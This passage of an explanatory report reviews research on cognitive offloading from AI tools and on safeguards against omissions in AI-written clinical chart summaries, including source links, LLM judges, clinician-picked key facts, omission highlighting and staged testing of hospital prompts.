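Much of the research on AI and offloading involves students. Agrawal, Sutar and Singh (2026), in *Cognitive Task Substitution, Cognitive Offloading, and Behavioral Dependency on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Technologies*, searched four databases and included 36 studies. Ten of these were theoretical papers, an expert framework or a computer simulation, with no human participants. The descriptions of the other 26 give the following breakdown:

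| Participants | Studies |
|---|---|
| Students and trainees | 13 |
| Professionals and other experts | 8 |
| Children or adults from the general population | 5 |

The eight studies of professionals included experiments on how clinicians and executives responded to AI advice, as well as interviews and surveys. None appears to have tested what the professionals later remembered or could do without AI. In one study, 89% of 46 educators reported a loss of skills, but this was their impression, not a test result.

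The longest memory test in the review involved 85 Brazilian undergraduates. After 45 days, those who had studied with ChatGPT answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for those who had studied in traditional ways. Agrawal and colleagues did not assess the quality of the individual studies, so their review is a better guide to what researchers have examined than to whether the findings are correct.

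The experiments on memory and understanding described above also used tasks set by the researchers, even when the participants were professional programmers. Of the three outcomes, only lasting skill has been tested in professionals doing their own work, in the disputed colonoscopy study.

An experienced doctor may lose less than a student would by reading a short summary. The words "severe aortic stenosis" remind a cardiologist of the likely symptoms, the risks and the drugs to avoid. But the cardiologist can't work out from medical knowledge that this woman had black stools in the spring if the summary leaves it out.

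## Tests of safeguards

The physician who read only the summary had no reason to look for the black stools. Some safeguards make a summary easier to check, some use software to look for gaps, and others prompt the reader to think before accepting it. All of them take time or attention. A safeguard that required her to read all 359 notes would let her catch the omission, but she would then gain nothing from the summary.

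### Links to the source

Source links let readers quickly check for false statements in a summary, but they don't reveal omissions. After senior doctors at NYU found more errors in hospital course summaries that had begun as AI drafts, the health system linked every fact in an AI summary to its source note, Becker's Hospital Review reported. If a summary omits a patient's black stools, for example, it contains no statement about them to link.

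Links also help only if clinicians open them, and no hospital appears to have published how often they do. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 80,465 requests that 2,635 Duke staff made to Scout over 11 months. Clicking one of Scout's citations opens a card with the original note or test result. The paper gives detailed figures on response times, costs and the wording of requests, but not on how often users opened the cards. In a survey of 100 users, the average rating for mental demand was 20 out of 100, which could mean that Scout works well or that its users do little checking.

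Checking every link would take too long for most visits. If a summary made 30 statements and each took ten seconds to check, the physician would need five minutes. The clinicians at NYU spent an average of about three minutes on the whole chart. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases as almost equal to their own work and changed only about 8% of the content, but they saved no time because they had to verify everything.

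What the reader sees after clicking also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency asked people to judge AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong, for example by changing a study's location from Scotland to Canada. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against an AI-written explanation of why the answer was correct.

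The paragraphs made checking faster, and people judged the answers about as accurately as they did with the full article. Checking was also fast with the explanations, but people who had them caught fewer of the wrong answers. A hospital should therefore link to the doctor's own words rather than to an AI's account of them.

Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw excerpts instead of full texts worked faster but missed more key information. For example, if a link opens on the sentence "stopped lisinopril" and the note mentions swelling two lines later, a physician may confirm that the drug was stopped without reading about the swelling. But longer excerpts can cause problems too. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a test with eight people, who found long passages hard to interpret and asked for highlighting. When a passage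 did not contain enough to check the answer, they often went back to searching the document by keyword.

Reading the sources is still worthwhile. In the dermatology experiment, Chanda and colleagues found that CORA was wrong on 7% of the questions where most physicians judged that a source supported its answer, and on 34% of the others. A missing or irrelevant source was therefore a useful warning, although physicians found it hard to reject the few wrong answers that seemed to have support.

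### Asking a language model what is missing

Hospitals can't pay doctors to check every AI-written text, so developers use LLM judges to look for errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested whether such judges notice omissions in notes of single consultations, not in chart summaries. The paper is by employees of Composo, the company that ran the audit of commercial scribes.

To know for certain what was missing, they had to build their own notes:

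1. They collected transcripts of consultations with actors, simulated visits and scripted conversations. Doctors' notes existed for many of these, but all 98 that the researchers checked differed from the transcript in some important way.
2. An AI model listed the facts in each transcript, and three AI critics checked the list. The researchers used it to correct the note until nothing on the list was missing.
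3. They made a copy of the note and removed one fact, then had other models confirm that the fact was gone. For comparison, they made other copies with an added or altered statement.
4. An LLM judge read the transcript with the intact note and, separately, with the flawed copy. It succeeded if it gave the flawed copy the lower score, and a tie counted as half a success.

The judges did well on added or altered statements, but the best of eight designs scored only 0.63 on omissions, where guessing would score 0.5.

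Even 0.63 overstates performance in practice, because a hospital has no intact copy for comparison and must decide whether to send a note back from that note alone. The design with the best score on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the intact ones, so a flag was almost no help in telling them apart. The researchers tried rewording the instructions, asking eight times instead of once and letting software improve the prompt, but none of these produced a usable detector.

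The likely reason is that a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to check. The researchers therefore had the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One method used separate steps and flagged a note if any fact graded as critical was missing. The other put the whole procedure into a single prompt and gave the model more room to reason.

| Method | Flawed notes flagged | Intact notes flagged | What the reader receives |
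|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, best of eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Fact list, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Fact list, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

The single prompt cost about 5 cents a note, and the separate steps cost 45 cents. The single prompt caught 58.9% of omissions graded as critical, while the separate steps caught 39.7%.

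Suppose a hospital runs the single prompt on 1,000 notes, of which 200 have an important omission. The prompt would flag about 74 of the 200 and 50 of the other 800. Staff would recheck these 124 notes and find an important omission in more than half. But the prompt would miss the other 126 faulty notes, so an unflagged note would still have a 14% chance of an important omission, compared with 20% before the test. The checker could make clinicians less careful if they assumed that unflagged notes were complete.

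Both methods did worst when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under a different heading. The single prompt flagged 4 of 57 such notes, and the separate steps flagged none. Many readers would still find the fact, but a physician who looks only under "Allergies" would miss an allergy recorded elsewhere.

The researchers also tried both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. With its original settings, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of notes with a known omission but also 44.2% of notes that the audit had cleared. After they reset the threshold, those rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the audit missed. A hospital would have to pay clinicians to label a sample of its own notes before it could set the threshold. The separate steps were more useful for showing what to fix. They flagged 45 notes with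 a known omission, and in 34 of those the flag named the same fact as the audit.

Checking a chart summary would be much harder. The method with separate steps checked about 38 facts per consultation, but 359 notes contain thousands, and a one-page summary should leave most of them out. The checker would have to identify which ones matter today. If it also missed the relevance of the black stools to a heart patient's breathlessness, it would pass a summary that omitted them.

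### Key facts chosen by clinicians

One way around that problem is to have doctors decide what matters. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for 30 hospital stays at Stanford. For each patient, at least one senior physician read the discharge summary written by the patient's doctor and picked three facts that a good summary must include. For one patient, these included a return visit the following week to have a small skin cancer removed. Ten language models then voted on whether an AI summary contained each fact.

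Seven physicians answered the same questions about 60 AI summaries. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% for chance agreement and 100% for perfect agreement. On the summaries written with GPT-4o, kappa was 81% between the models' majority vote and the physicians' majority. It averaged 67% between each physician and the majority of their colleagues.

These models did far better than the judges in the Composo study because their task was easier. They only had to check whether a particular fact was in the summary. The physicians had already done the hard part, deciding which facts to look for.

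GPT-4o's summaries included 48% of the facts that senior physicians considered essential when it was given a single prompt. They included 65% with MedAgentBrief, the workflow that Stanford later piloted, at a higher cost. Even the better version therefore left out about a third of these facts. In the invented calculation, a rate of 65% would help a reader who finds 40% of details unaided but harm one who finds 70%. The newer models in the study generally did better than GPT-4o.

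The method can also miss important omissions. The physicians took the key facts from a doctor's discharge summary, so a fact the doctor forgot could not be on the list. They could also start from facts suggested by a language model, which may have favoured the kind of fact that models already pick out. Because the list had only three facts per patient, a summary could get full marks and still omit a drug reaction.

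Because someone has to choose the facts for each patient, the method is better suited to testing a new model or prompt than to checking every summary. A hospital could keep a set of such cases and rerun them whenever its supplier changes the software.

### Showing the reader possible omissions

CARE, the system Bedi and colleagues tested, works while the clinician is reviewing a summary. It scores every sentence in the source for importance and for how well the summary covers it, then highlights the sentences that seem important and missing. The researchers set the thresholds for highlighting on documents whose omissions they had already labelled, so that on average no more than 15% of omissions would go unhighlighted.

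The three clinicians who tested the highlighting software found about half of the omissions without the highlights. With the highlights, either the clinician or the software marked 79.0% of the omissions, and the reviews took no longer (11.3 minutes with highlights and 11.4 without).

That figure includes every omission the software highlighted, even if the clinician ignored the highlight. The share of omissions that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. In an automated check of the edited summaries, clinicians had reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE. The system therefore showed clinicians more of the missing facts, but there is no good evidence that it made the final summaries more complete.

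The highlights also became less useful as documents got longer. For short radiology reports, CARE had to highlight about a quarter of the source sentences to meet its target. For discharge records averaging 359 sentences, it had to highlight 236, or about two-thirds. At that rate, the breathless woman's physician would need over two and a half hours to read about 39,000 highlighted words. Even then, CARE left at least one omission unmarked in more than half of the long documents.

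### Prompts that make the reader think

Other safeguards are meant to change how people use the AI. "Cognitive forcing functions" deliberately slow users down, for example by requiring them to explain why a suggestion might be wrong before they can accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but users often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. A clinician who sees a prompt on every chart may also learn to click through it. In Skitka's flight simulator, including the word "Verify" on every prompt made no difference.

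The trial of behavioural nudges is the closest to medical practice. Physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in some of its advice. The trial concerned diagnosis, so even a large effect would not show that nudges help readers notice a fact missing from a summary.

Feedback on people's habits has had some success outside medicine. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions online and then took a test without AI. Most could ask a chatbot for hints or the full answer. Between exercises, some of them saw a message about how much help they had requested and what that could mean for their skills.

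The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for the full answer. Someone who would otherwise have asked for it in 50% of exercises would ask in about 32%. The feedback also raised the odds of a correct answer in the test by about half, enough to take someone from 60% correct to 69%. To reward people for using less help, a correct answer earned ten points without the chatbot's solution and one point with it, but this had no clear effect on either outcome.

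In a study by Kewenig and colleagues, planning aids improved people's documents but took more mental effort. Everyone then did a second writing task without the aids. Those who had used them earlier still wrote better documents, and there was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. But hospitals want summary tools to reduce effort.

These two experiments address lost skill and shallow thinking, not missing details. Telling a junior doctor that she has opened no original notes this week might encourage her to practise reading them, but it would not help her find the note that mentions the black stools.

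### Testing prompts before others use them

A hospital can also catch errors before a tool reaches most of its users. At Duke, staff can save a Scout request and share it with colleagues, and the evidence they need depends on how many people will use it:

| Users | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| One | None beyond Scout's general approval; the user checks each answer |
| About 1 to 5, as a trial | Over 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patients |
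| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 test runs, also assessed for safety |
| Everyone eligible | Central approval and continuing automated checks |

This kind of testing has caught at least one dangerous error. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a discharge summary request found that the model occasionally misread doses written in prose and added them up wrongly. Yeh and colleagues report that the results looked plausible, so only reviewers familiar with how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke changed the request so that the model copied medication details word for word and did no dose calculations, and later applied the same rule to all of Scout.

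The early stages of testing are weak, though. With five patients, a request has to succeed for all five to exceed 85%, but one that fails for 30% of patients would still have a 17% chance of passing. After 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the thresholds.

Most use also falls outside the upper stages. Staff had saved 752 requests by August 2026, two of which had completed central approval. Saved requests accounted for 19% of all use. For the rest, staff typed or pasted in their own instructions, and only the user checked for completeness.

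Duke removed the one-click option to search a patient's entire history, partly because such a request cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. The replacement covers two years, although users can still enter earlier dates by hand. In May, before Duke had finished phasing out the old option, staff chose it for almost a third of requests. The change is sensible, but it can create a new gap. If the breathless woman's reaction to lisinopril happened five years ago, a two-year search could miss it unless a more recent note mentions it.

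### Practices that remain untested

Several further measures follow from these results, but no published trial appears to have tested whether they help readers of chart summaries miss fewer details.

One safeguard is a must-include list for facts that are dangerous to overlook, such as drug reactions, blood thinners, implanted devices and test results that nobody has followed up. The software would look for each item separately and always print a line for it, even if it found nothing, because readers notice an empty line more easily than a missing one. The evidence is indirect. Language models are better at finding a named fact than at noticing that something is absent, and Asgari and colleagues' scribe made fewer major omissions when its prompt asked for allergies by name. The heart failure summaries in Boston used a similar list of questions but did not clearly improve physicians' answers.

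A list could also mislead. A physician may read "no drug reactions found" as "no drug reactions", even though the software never received the nurses' notes. Where the record has a separate allergy field, copying it directly would be safer than asking a model to summarise it. No list will include everything, and one for breathless patients would probably leave out black stools in the spring. Each added line also makes the summary longer and the other lines easier to overlook.

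Another untested practice is to review a sample of records in full. A clinician would read a patient's whole record without seeing the summary, write down what matters for the visit and then compare those notes with the summary. Unlike the elusion test, this could uncover facts that matter only in combination. It would also give the hospital its own estimate of how often summaries omit important facts.

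The drawback is that reviewing a median emergency record takes four hours, so ten reviews would take a full working week. If one summary in ten had an important omission, there would be a 35% chance that ten reviews found none. Thirty reviews would reduce that chance to 4% but would take 120 hours. The hospital would also need to store each summary exactly as the clinician saw it.

A simpler idea is to ask the physician what she is looking for before she sees the summary. If she typed "heart failure, lung clot, anaemia", the software could search the notes for each, and the search for anaemia might find the black stools. This borrows from the planning aids and would take perhaps 20 seconds per patient. It would not help with a diagnosis she hadn't thought of, and a physician with three new patients an hour might soon leave the box empty.

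The summary could also state what it was based on, for example "12 of 359 notes, from the past two years". This would take a second to read and would correct the impression that the AI had gone through everything. It is unknown whether a hurried physician would then open any of the other 347 notes.
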